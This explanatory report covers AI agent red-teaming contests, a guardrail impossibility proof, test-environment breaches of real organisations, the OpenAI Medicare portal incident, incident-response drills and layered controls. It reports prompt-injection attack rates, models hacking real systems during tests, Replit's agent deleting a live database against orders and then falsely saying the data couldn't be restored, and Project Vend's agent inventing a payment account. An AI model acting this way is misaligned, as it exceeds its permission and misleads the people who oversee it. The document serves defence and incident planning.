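Companies that sell agents have reason to publish favourable tests, so contests run by outsiders are useful evidence. Gray Swan, a security company, held one in March and April 2025. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and several AI developers sponsored it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models. The 44 scenarios imitated business deployments, with simulated tools and written policies. Automated judges scored the attacks, and government experts settled appeals.

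Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Every model broke its policy in every type of scenario. Attacks succeeded in 12.7% of user sessions overall, with a rate of 27.1% for instructions hidden in outside material and 5.7% for direct messages. When the goal was a forbidden action, such as an improper purchase, hidden instructions succeeded in 36.8% of sessions and direct messages in 4.2%.

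The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and ran them on 19 models. A single attempt caused a violation in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and for most models ten attempts were enough in nearly all scenarios. These rates are higher partly because the selected attacks had already worked on at least one model.

Dziemian and colleagues describe the next contest, which involved Gray Swan, UK AISI, its US counterpart CAISI and several developers. It had 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios, and an attack usually counted only if the agent also hid it from the user in its final answer. Participants again found successful attacks against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that used business-style tools (4.82%) than against agents that wrote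 code (2.51%).

The fall from 12.7% in the first contest to single figures in the second is not evidence of progress, because the first rate is per session and the second is per attempt. The second contest also required concealment. Per attempt, the success rates were about 3.4% in the first contest and 3.2% in the second, but the scenarios and models differed too much for a fair comparison.

Participants in the second contest could see the agent's whole conversation and knew which action they had to make it take. Most real attackers know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Attackers who could respond to the agent over several turns might do better. The contest also tested models with simulated tools and without a particular company's rule checks and reviewers. Its results can help a company choose a model but can't replace a test of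 the finished system.

An agent still needs a new test after its model is changed. The attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while attacks on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that security tests must keep changing because attackers do. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat the contest with new scenarios and models.

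A smaller contest in September 2025 suggests that layers slow attackers down. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analysed 217 active players who attempted 11 challenges over ten days. About 98% solved the introductory challenge and about 34% solved the last, which had several defensive steps. The last challenge may also have been harder in other ways, and some players may have run out of time, so the difference doesn't measure what the extra steps contributed.

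### What the NIST proof shows

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced in June 2026 that one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, had proved a limit on such defences. NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems* quotes him as saying that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts", but the formal proof supports a narrower claim.

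Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, represents guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. He adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to show that, for any checker, some true statement exists that the checker can't verify. The argument has four steps:

1. Choose a number *n* and take the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n* bits".
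2. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement is true for infinitely many of them.
3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of these prompts. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until the checker accepted one, and output that prompt.
4. The length of this search program grows only with the logarithm of *n*, so for a large *n* it is shorter than *n* bits. It would then be a short program that outputs a prompt which, according to the verified statement, no short program can output. That is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement.

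The unverifiable statement is about the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful. A guardrail can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that outputs it. For example, a guardrail that blocked every prompt would stop every attack, though it would be useless. Vassilev therefore needs a further argument to conclude that some prompt will evade any policy. He argues informally that language is so ambiguous that attackers have practically unlimited ways to disguise what they want.

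He also presents a version for real systems, which limit prompt length. A complete list of forbidden prompts could then exist in principle, but he points out that no organisation has the resources to test every possible prompt.

Vassilev counts policy engines among the guardrails, though the proof doesn't show that a prompt can get a £900 refund past a correct check that allows at most £500. The prompt may lead the model to propose the refund, but the check only compares the amount with the limit.

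NIST recommends that organisations keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make a successful attack require more resources than attackers have. The contests, in which every model failed, support this advice better than the proof does.

### Isolation and ownership

A test can cause harm if the agent reaches real systems. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs from its cybersecurity tests and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left access open. In one case, a model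 obtained a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.

The earliest incidents dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't detected them either. Anthropic concluded that checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

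Meta disclosed a similar incident in August, which it also attributed to a configuration error. Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model changed the other company's internal systems. Willison (2026) quotes a report that Google later confirmed its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May. Irregular was also involved in the Meta and Google tests. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes the errors at Anthropic and Meta from OpenAI's case. There, an agent reached the internet through a previously unknown vulnerability, so correct settings would not have been enough to stop it.

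These models were trying to break into computers, which a refund agent is not supposed to do. But a test copy of a procurement agent can still place real orders if it includes the live email account. A safer copy uses invented suppliers and patients, and replaces the payment and email services with dummies that only record what the agent sent. Before the test, someone should try to reach an outside address from inside the copy and confirm that the attempt fails. Rule checks and reviewers should stay as they are in the live system, since the purpose of the test is to find out how well they work.

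The organisation should also name an employee as the test's owner, even if it hires a testing company. The owner approves the scope, confirms the isolation, watches the logs and can stop the test. In Anthropic's case, either side could have found the open connection, but neither did. Anthropic has since said it will approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

The owner also has to decide which staff to tell about the test in advance. Reviewers who know about it will probably read more carefully than usual, which would make the results look better than everyday performance. But if the security team doesn't know, it may respond to a simulated attack by shutting down the live agent. That could be a useful rehearsal if the owner has planned for it.

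## What happens when an agent causes an incident, and how is the response rehearsed?

When an agent has paid a false supplier or moved an urgent message down a nurse's list, the organisation has to limit the harm, correct what it can and find out how far the mistake has spread. The work usually follows this order:

1. Detect the problem and tell someone who has the authority to act.
2. Stop the agent.
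3. Revoke its credentials, the passwords and access tokens that it uses to reach other systems.
4. Preserve the execution trace.
5. Find every affected record.
6. Reverse the actions that staff can reverse, and compensate for the rest.
7. Notify the people, companies and regulators who need to know.
8. Repair the fault.
9. Restart the agent, at first with narrower powers.

Some steps happen at the same time. For example, a bank may be able to hold a payment only briefly, so one person should phone the bank while another copies the logs.

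### Stopping the agent

SANS, which trains security staff, drew up nine readiness questions after AI agents attacked an AI company in July 2026. One was whether anyone would be paged within an hour if a slow attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. The company's software had raised alerts during the attack, but at too low a severity. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) proposes controls for companies that run many agents, and suggests that the most serious alerts go straight to the executive accountable for the agent instead of through the usual queue.

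Delay can be expensive because an agent keeps working while people discuss what to do. If a refund agent issues three wrong £40 refunds a minute, half an hour spent looking for a manager costs £3,600. The person on duty should therefore be able to stop the agent without asking permission, even though they will sometimes stop it when nothing is wrong.

An emergency stop should work outside the model, because the model may not follow a typed instruction to stop. If the gateway refuses every call from the agent's identity, the agent can't act even if its software is still running.

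Stopping an agent should also affect as few others as possible. In IT Brew, Jared Phipps of JetStream Security, which sells software for governing agents, compares a full shutdown to closing an assembly plant because one machine has a fault. Telukunta and colleagues recommend separate switches for groups of agents and for the whole fleet, and a separate identity for each agent. If three agents share one login, staff can't revoke it without stopping all three.

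Revoking credentials is a separate step because an access token can remain valid after the agent stops, and anyone who has copied it can keep using it. The agents in the July attack had stolen credentials. SANS asks how long it would take a company to replace all its credentials, including those that belong to software.

Stopping an agent prevents new tool calls but doesn't affect calls that other systems have already accepted. Once the bank has a payment instruction, the money moves whether or not the agent is running. A sent email is already in the recipient's inbox, and the recipient may have acted on it. A payment scheduled for 3 p.m. will still go out if the schedule is stored in the finance system, so staff also have to check the queues of connected systems.

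### Preserving the trace and finding affected records

Before anyone rebuilds the agent's server, staff should copy the trace, the conversation, the agent's stored memory and the versions in use to a place that the agent's account can't change. Telukunta and colleagues recommend signed records, which reveal later alterations. SANS asks whether a company could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, or only say that it had found no evidence of tampering. Complete logs make that proof possible.

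The search for affected records starts from one known mistake. Suppose the agent paid an account that someone had added to the supplier register without verification. Staff should look for every payment to an unverified account since the fault began, which may be weeks before anyone noticed it. They should also check payments made by other agents that run the same version.

The mistake may also have spread through records that other agents read. Telukunta and colleagues describe a hypothetical IT agent that mistakes a harmless login anomaly for a stolen password and writes its conclusion to a shared store. Other agents read it and lock users' accounts. Correcting the first ticket would leave those accounts locked. If each entry is labelled with the agent that wrote it, staff can trace what followed from that entry.

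Companies seem less confident about measuring a rogue agent's impact than about detecting the agent. In a survey reported by IT Brew, nine in ten IT leaders said they could find a rogue agent, but only 26% thought they could measure its impact within minutes. WanAware, which ran the survey, sells monitoring software, and the answers are self-assessments.

### Reversal and compensation

A reversal restores the earlier state. A compensating action leaves the original action in the record and offsets its effect, as a credit note offsets an invoice. The following examples show how much depends on timing.

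| Action | While staff can still reverse it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | Cancel it before the supplier accepts | Return the goods and pay any fee |
| Payment to a wrong account | Cancel it before the bank sends it | Ask the bank to recover it, then make a claim |
| Refund that was too large | Cancel it before it leaves the account | Ask the customer to repay, or accept the loss |
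| Message with wrong advice | Withdraw it if it is still in a queue | Send a correction and phone anyone at risk |
| Patient moved down a list | Restore the position | Contact the patient and assess any harm from the delay |
| Deleted data | Restore a backup | Re-enter anything added since the backup |

Telukunta and colleagues would build such compensating actions into the gateway. Each tool's designer then has to decide in advance how to offset the tool's effects, and an organisation may find that some tools have effects it can't acceptably offset. Those tools are good candidates for requiring approval before an agent uses them.

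A hurried reversal can cause a second incident. Suppose an agent changed 400 customers' delivery addresses and 30 of those customers have since corrected theirs. Restoring all 400 from a backup would overwrite the 30 corrections. The script that reverses the changes should compare each record with what the agent wrote and skip any that someone has changed since. Its actions should go through the same rule checks as the agent's. It should also record each reversal, so that running it twice doesn't charge a customer twice.

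### Restarting the agent

After the repair, the organisation can return to an earlier version of the agent or release a corrected one. Telukunta and colleagues advise rolling back code, prompts and rules together, since an old prompt may not work with new rules.

They also propose linking an agent's freedom to an error budget, the number of wrong decisions that the organisation is prepared to accept in a period:

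error budget = (1 − target success rate) × number of decisions

With a target of 99.5% and 2,000 orders a month, the budget is 10 wrong orders. If an incident has used 8, the agent could restart with a person approving every order, and regain its usual powers once a new month's budget is available and the repair has held. Managers under pressure to resume work would then have a rule agreed in advance. But a count treats a wrong £40 order and a wrong £40,000 order alike, so a purchasing department would do better to set the budget in pounds. Telukunta and colleagues present no test of the rule.

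### The Services Australia timeline

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. It was an internal research agent assigned to study medical spending, and it lacked the safeguards usual in OpenAI's public models. Emails and messages released to the Australian parliament on 23 November document the response. The intervals below come from the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which uses Australian time and so dates the breach to 19 June (18 June in the United States).

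| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record of it (by 12 August) | Up to 54 days |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email to the agency (10 September) | At least 29 days |
| Email to the first person reading it | 35.5 hours |
| Reading the email to taking the portal offline (15 September) | 4 days 4 hours |
| Portal offline to the Prime Minister's office hearing of it | About 4 days |

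About 94% of the time between the breach and the shutdown had passed before the agency received the email, so a faster response by the agency could have saved a few days at most. OpenAI found the breach only in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. The agency hadn't noticed it either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

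Those few days still mattered, because the email described a way to run commands on the server without a password. OpenAI had sent the email at 2.42 a.m. to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They read it on a Friday afternoon and began validating it on the Monday. With help from its penetration testers, the agency confirmed the vulnerability on the Tuesday and took the portal offline that evening.

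Staff could have taken the portal offline on the Friday, since a statistics service can be down for a weekend without much harm. But if an agency shut down a service whenever it received an unverified email, anyone could close the service by sending one. A call to OpenAI could have settled whether the email was genuine. OpenAI had offered a briefing, but the timeline shows no contact with the company until the Australian Signals Directorate got in touch on the Wednesday, the day after the shutdown.

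OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials. The agency then searched its own logs to check whether the agent had done anything OpenAI had not reported. This was sensible because OpenAI's statement depended on its own records.

OpenAI has since apologised. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that new monitoring lets staff stop training if a model misuses the internet, as Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports.

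### The Replit restoration

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. In posts on X, he wrote that the agent had deleted his live database although he had told it to make no changes. The agent then told him that a rollback couldn't restore the data. He tried one anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion, said the company had backups, and announced that it would separate development databases from live ones.

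An organisation shouldn't rely on an agent's account of how much damage it has done or whether staff can repair it. Lemkin recovered his data because he tested the agent's claim. Separating the databases is a more important fix than recovering the data, because it limits what a later mistake can damage.

Neither of these agents bought goods or served customers. The delays in Australia would be just as possible with a purchasing agent, but a payment can't be restored from a backup like Replit's.

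### Who must hear about it, and when

The organisation first notifies those who can still limit the harm. A bank needs to know about a false payment within minutes, and a patient whose message was delayed needs a call before any regulator does. The organisation may also have to tell its insurer, auditor and model supplier.

Legal deadlines depend mainly on what the incident affected, and several laws can apply at once. The main EU laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) for finance, the NIS2 directive on cyber security and the AI Act. In the United States, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule applies to listed companies.

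| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The organisation that decides how the personal data is used | Data protection authority, and affected people if their risk is high | 72 hours after becoming aware; affected people without undue delay |
| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Financial supervisor | 4 hours after classing an IT incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware; later reports follow |
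| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in sectors such as health, energy and transport | National cyber security authority or response team | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 hours, final report within a month of that |
| AI Act | The provider of a high-risk system | Market surveillance authority | At most 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for the most widespread incidents |
| SEC rule | Listed companies | Investors, through a public filing | Four business days after deciding that a cyber security incident is material |

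GDPR requires no report to the authority if a breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The United Kingdom's version keeps the 72-hour limit. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the EU limit to 96 hours and restricting the reporting duty to high-risk breaches, so organisations should check which version is in force.

The AI Act's duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for those systems have been postponed until December 2027, so the duty will probably have little effect before then.

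Many mistakes by business agents trigger none of these duties. If an agent refunds £900 too much but discloses no personal data, the organisation usually does not have to tell a regulator. It still needs to set its own deadline for telling the people affected.

A legal deadline can start running when someone becomes aware of an incident, so staff should record that time. They should also send a first report without waiting for every detail, because GDPR, DORA and NIS2 all allow the rest to follow later.

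### Australia's planned reporting rule

News reports disagree about whether Australia has made AI incident reporting compulsory. On 10 November 2026, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it commissioned after the Medicare breach. Mint's *How Australia Plans To Regulate AI Amid Global Safety Concerns* lists mandatory incident reporting among them. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation, which is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting within a set time. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) confirms that the recommendations create no new duty and set no start date.

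Australia seems likely to require companies to report AI incidents. National AI standards due by the end of 2026 are to specify how companies must notify the government, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The length of the reporting period is unclear. Companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, which may encourage early reports, since a company that fears a fine has a reason to keep investigating before it tells anyone. Xinhua reports that OpenAI supports a mandatory framework.

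The duties Australia is considering would apply to AI companies. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* lists six, including prompt notification of incidents and independent assessment of models. A shop that uses another company's model to handle refunds would probably benefit from incident reports more often than it would have to write them.

### Deployer and model supplier

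The deployer, the organisation that uses the agent in its business, usually has to answer to the customer. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The sum was small and the chatbot only answered questions, but the airline's argument should be even weaker for a company that lets an agent issue refunds, because that company has given its agent more authority.

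Reporting laws divide the work between the supplier and the company using the system. Under GDPR, a supplier that processes personal data for a company must tell the company about a breach without undue delay, and the company reports it to the authority. Under the AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, then the authority. A firm that turns a bought language model into a triage product and sells it under its own name is the provider of that product, even though another company built the model.

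The deployer and the supplier each hold evidence that the other lacks. The deployer has the tool calls, the business records and its own rules. The supplier knows whether it changed the model that week and whether other customers have reported the same fault. The supplier may delete its copy of the conversations after a fixed period, so the deployer should ask on the first day of the incident for them to be kept. The two sides can agree in the contract on an emergency contact for each, a deadline for warnings and how long the supplier keeps its logs.

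The Medicare breach was different because OpenAI both built and ran the agent, and Services Australia was not its customer. A contract would not have helped. SANS asks whether a company's plan covers a vendor's internal test breaking into the company's systems, including whom to call and what to request. After the breach, Services Australia's security chief wanted to stop OpenAI from publishing anything without mutual agreement. Publication terms are easier to settle in advance when there is a contract.

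In September 2026, OpenAI said that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting unintended behaviour in training, evaluation or deployment, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. News reports that month, cited in the emails on the Medicare breach, gave OpenAI's own timetable as six business days for incidents ready for disclosure and 12 for those needing a minor investigation.

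### Discussion exercises and live drills

In a discussion exercise, often called a tabletop, an organiser reads out events and the people who would handle the incident explain what they would do, whom they would call and what they would need. Two hours is usually enough to discover problems such as nobody having the bank's emergency number, or two managers each thinking the other can stop the agent. The exercise doesn't test whether the emergency stop works.

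To test that, staff run a live drill in which they press the stop, revoke a real credential and restore a real backup to a separate machine while someone records the times. They can do most of this on an isolated copy, with a dummy payment service like those used in penetration tests. But the stop may work on the copy and fail on the live system, so the company should also stop the live agent at a quiet hour. The test ends when the gateway refuses a harmless call from that agent, which is stronger evidence that the stop worked than a change in the button's color.

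Telukunta and colleagues recommend drilling the emergency stop and override every quarter and recording the times. They also suggest injecting faults, such as a false response from a tool, to see whether the other controls react. Their scoring scheme is less demanding, requiring at least annual drills for a score of 0.75 out of 1 and measurement of trends in drill times for the top score.

Several of the SANS questions can become short drills of their own:

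- Pick a service account at random, and time how long it takes to establish what it has done in the last 90 days and what it can reach.
- Give the team a weekend's logs, and time how long it takes to produce one timeline that everyone accepts. The July attack left about 20,000 commands to reconstruct.
- Run two serious incidents in the same week.
- If staff use a commercial language model to analyse logs, give it realistic attack records and see whether its safety controls refuse them.

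SANS sells courses on these skills, so it has an interest in finding companies unprepared. The questions are still useful because staff can answer them with a time or a record instead of rating their own confidence.

### A drill for a purchasing agent

In this invented scenario, a British company's agent pays invoices from approved suppliers. A fake supplier has been on the approved register for nine days. The agent paid it £14,000 on Thursday and £21,500 at 13:40 on Friday, and another £10,500 is due at 15:00. The drill runs on an isolated copy of the company's systems, and a colleague plays the bank.

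The organiser knows three things that the team doesn't. The £14,000 has gone. The receiving bank still has the £21,500 but will release it at 14:45. A second supplier in the register, with a different name and an unpaid invoice, uses the same bank account.

| Time | Event | Decision for the team |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | An alert reports a payment to an unverified account | Who responds, and how serious is it? |
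| 14:12 | The bank phones to ask whether the £21,500 payment is genuine | Who may tell the bank to hold the money? |
| 14:20 | The finance system shows the payment due at 15:00 | Is stopping the agent enough, or must someone cancel the payment too? |
| 14:35 | A real supplier complains that its urgent order has stalled | Who places orders by hand? |
| 14:50 | An engineer offers to rebuild the agent's server | Has anyone copied the trace? |
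| 15:10 | The trace shows that the agent emailed the false supplier the names and mobile numbers of 12 site managers | Who warns the managers, and does the data protection authority need a report? |
| 15:30 | The model supplier asks for the logs | What may the company share? |
| 16:00 | The finance director wants the agent back for month-end invoices | Under what conditions can it restart? |

The 15:10 event falls on a Friday to test weekend cover. In the UK, the 72 hours include weekends, so any report would be due by 15:10 on Monday.

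A team might get these results:

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alert to first response | 10 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Alert to agent stopped | 15 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Agent stopped to credentials revoked | 10 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Alert to request that the bank hold the money | 20 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 15:00 payment cancelled in time | Yes | Yes |
| Affected payments and invoices found | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
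| Share of paid money recovered | 61% | 61% |

The recovered share looks perfect, since no team could have recovered the £14,000:

21,500 / (14,000 + 21,500) = 61%

But the team asked the bank to hold the money at 14:38, and if it had asked eight minutes later, none of the money would have been saved. The time of the request is therefore a better measure of the team's performance than the share of the money saved. The bank had phoned at 14:12, so the most useful fix might be to let the clerk who answers that call put a hold on any payment.

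The company should also count the cancelled £10,500 in a separate total of prevented losses, because that money never left the account. Counting it as recovered would raise the recovered share to 70%.

The team missed the second supplier because it had searched by name. A search by bank account would have found that supplier, and the company can make that search a permanent check. The organiser should record each fix with an owner and a date, and test it in the next drill.

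### Evidence that drills help

Telukunta and colleagues report that, on the large agent platforms they have operated, emergency stops, overrides and rollbacks stayed useful only when staff practiced using them. They give no figures, so the claim rests on the experience of people who also propose the framework. It is plausible because a phone number can change, or a new tool can bypass the gateway, without anyone noticing until they try the old procedure.

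Their study of 62 public incidents adds indirect support. Operational weaknesses, such as missing monitoring and poor rollback, contributed to 79% of them. Language models did the initial coding of the incidents, and the study doesn't compare organisations that ran drills with those that didn't. The researchers also scored 35 agent deployments from public documents. These averaged 0.23 for human supervision and 0.24 for operations, well below 0.75, the score that requires annual drills. Companies rarely publish their drill records, so the real scores are probably higher.

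Official guidance on rehearsing AI incidents is still general. NIST's guide to exercises for IT plans dates from 2006 and describes discussion exercises and simulations in which staff perform their duties. The US cyber security agency CISA held two AI tabletop exercises in 2024 and used them to write a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and government should share information about AI incidents. *Keep Australians safe*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, refers to the government's general crisis management framework when discussing AI-related incidents. A company that wants to rehearse an incident involving a purchasing or refund agent will mostly have to write its own script.

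A company can measure whether its drills help. Teams usually get faster when they repeat a scenario, partly because they remember the answers, so the company should change the scenario each quarter and keep the measures the same. Four results a year are too few to establish a trend quickly. If the times to stop the agent were 31, 18, 24 and 12 minutes, the team might have improved, or the last scenario might have been easier. Unannounced tests of only stopping the agent are short, so the company could run one every month and see much sooner whether the time is falling.

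## How do the layers work together in procurement, triage and customer service?

Purchase orders, patients' messages and customer complaints can all pass through the same layers, but the layers protect some better than others. A purchase is a tool call that names a supplier and an amount, and a rule can check both. When a triage agent ranks a message too low, the tool call is still permitted and its arguments are still valid. A customer-service agent can make a false promise without calling any tool except the one that sends the reply.

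### One purchase through every layer

The numbers in this example are invented. A department of a British company asks for 40 laptops with 16 GB of memory and has £30,000 to spend. The agent has quotes from three suppliers: £598 per laptop from Alder, £640 from Birch and £655 from Hazel. The company buys only from suppliers on its approved register, and a person must approve any order above £5,000.

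Some controls take effect before the request arrives. The agent's account can read quotes and create orders, but it can't edit the register or pay invoices. The company also closed an old web form after penetration testers used it to bypass the gateway and place an order.

| Stage | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal | The agent picks the cheapest quote, £23,920 from Alder | Rule check refuses because Alder isn't on the register |
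| Second proposal | The agent picks Birch, for £25,600 | Rule check accepts the supplier and the total, and marks the order for approval |
| Model judge | The judge compares the order with the request and finds that Birch's quote is for laptops with 8 GB | Order goes back to the agent |
| Third proposal | The agent picks Birch's 16 GB model at £668, for £26,720 | Rule check and judge accept it |
| Anomaly detection | The price is close to that of the last laptop order, and Birch's bank details haven't changed for two years | No alert |
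| Human review | A purchasing officer sees the exact order, both Birch quotes and the register entry | Approved |
| Execution | The gateway repeats the rule check and sends the order | Order placed |
| Delivery | 39 laptops arrive with an invoice for 40 | Three-way match holds the payment |

The rule check caught the unapproved supplier, but it couldn't catch the wrong amount of memory because the department had stated that requirement in free text. The judge's objection led to a change in the purchase order, so the rule check had to run again.

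All the layers missed one mistake. Hazel's £655 quote was already for a 16 GB model, so the company paid £520 too much. No rule required the lowest price, the total looked normal, and the officer's screen showed only quotes from the supplier the agent had chosen.

*Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) follows an imaginary purchasing agent through a similar sequence. The paper combines 24 earlier sources and contains no new experiments. It lists the minimum a company should log for any action with outside effects, including the account that acted, the rule version, the state of the records at that moment, the exact call, any approval and the resulting order number. Without the state of the records, an investigator can't tell whether the agent broke a rule or followed it using old data.

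### The same purchase with an outdated record

Now suppose the legal department suspended Birch on Monday. The request arrives on Wednesday, but the purchasing software uses a copy of the register from Sunday night.

| Layer | What it reads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent's account | Allowed, because the account may create orders |
| Rule check | Sunday's copy | Allowed, because the copy lists Birch as approved |
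| Model judge | The request, the quote and a lookup in Sunday's copy | Allowed |
| Anomaly detection | Two years of ordinary orders from Birch | No alert |
| Human review | A screen filled from Sunday's copy | Approved, unless the officer has heard about the suspension |
| Three-way match | The order, the receipt and the invoice | Paid once the quantities agree |

The rule check, the judge and the reviewer all rely on Sunday's copy. The other layers don't check the supplier's approval status, and Birch's long record of normal orders makes an alert less likely.

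Koch and Wellbrock describe a failure of this kind, in which the agent retrieves an old supplier record and sends a valid-looking order to an unapproved supplier. They attribute it to a rule that existed but didn't apply when the order was sent. In the Birch case, the gateway should look up the supplier in the live register immediately before sending the order. This check also protects the company if the legal department suspends a supplier while an order is waiting for approval.

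Copying the register more often reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it. If Birch receives two orders a day and the software copies the register weekly, a suspension takes an average of three and a half days to reach the agent, and about seven orders go out before then. Copying it nightly reduces the average to one order.

A live lookup won't help if nobody has entered the legal department's decision in the register. The company then needs another source, such as the legal department's own list, which staff could compare with open orders each morning.

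Companies can test for stale data in advance. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a proposed evaluation method with no test results yet, recommends scenarios with outdated records and replays in which the authority or evidence has changed. For example, a tester could suspend a dummy supplier and time how long the agent keeps ordering from it.

A stricter rule can block legitimate purchases. Koch and Wellbrock give the example of a check that blocks every supplier outside the catalogue, including one the company needs in an emergency. The company would need an exception procedure with its own approver. Otherwise, staff will probably buy the goods without the agent, and the order will bypass the other checks too.

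### How much protection three layers provide

Suppose a rule check misses 20% of bad orders, a model judge misses 30% and a reviewer misses 40%. If their misses are independent, the share of bad orders that gets past all three is:

0.20 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.024, or 2.4%

Now suppose that in 10% of bad orders, all three rely on the same wrong record and therefore all fail. The overall miss rates stay the same, so out of every 100 bad orders the rule check misses those 10 and another 10 of the remaining 90. The judge misses another 20 and the reviewer another 30. The share that gets past all three is now:

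0.10 + 0.90 × (10/90 × 20/90 × 30/90) = 0.107, or 10.7%

| Share of bad orders with a shared wrong record | Bad orders that get past all three layers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 10.7% |
| 20% | 20.0% |

In the last row, the judge and the reviewer add nothing, because they also miss every order that the rule check misses. A company that tested each layer separately would measure the same 20%, 30% and 40% in all four cases and couldn't tell which row described its own system.

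These numbers also help in choosing which layer to add next. In the 10% row, a fourth layer that misses half of all bad orders reduces the share that gets through only from 10.7% to 10.3% if it reads the same record as the others. If it uses a separate source, such as a phone call to the legal department, and its misses are unrelated to the others', the share falls to 5.4%. A mediocre check that uses a separate source can therefore stop more bad orders than a good check that reads the same record.

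To measure how layers combine, researchers have to test them separately and together, as the tests of JevAct did on 50 airline tasks. The failure rate was 50% without the gate, 32% with only the code that reads the records, and 42.9% with only the model that reads the conversation. If each part removed the same proportion of failures whether or not the other was present, the two together would leave:

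50% × (32 / 50) × (42.9 / 50) = 27.5%

The measured figure was 28%. The two parts read different information, which may be why their effects combined so well. But with one attempt per task, each task changes the result by two points, so the close match could be luck. Kohli's nine judges all answered the same question from the same text, and were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

Testing layers by removing one at a time can be misleading. If a rule check and a reviewer both catch the same 100 bad orders, removing either one lets no more bad orders through, and a manager might conclude that the company needs neither. Three layers have only eight on/off combinations, so a company can test every combination on an isolated copy of the system.

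### Project Vend

In the first phase of Project Vend, in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, named Claudius, used the model Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack.

The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that the agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to customers who asked, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had invented. When an employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for the staff discount, the agent announced that it would stop issuing discount codes, but it resumed within days.

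Ordinary software could have prevented several of these losses without a better model. A checkout can reject any price below cost, and the payment account can come from a fixed field that the agent can't edit.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, first Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. The agent could now always see what each item had cost, and it could collect payment before ordering. Its instructions required it to research the price and delivery time before answering a request. It still could not pay suppliers itself, so each purchase required a person.

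Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic considers the required procedures one of the most effective changes, but it changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, so no one can tell how much each contributed. The procedures were written instructions that the agent could ignore. They seem to have helped more with ordinary customers than with colleagues who were trying to trick the agent.

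Anthropic also added a supervisor agent, Seymour Cash, that acted as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. But the supervisor tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, so the shop kept losing revenue. A company that tracked only discounts would have considered the supervisor a success. A cap on the total value given to each customer would have covered discounts, free items, refunds and store credits.

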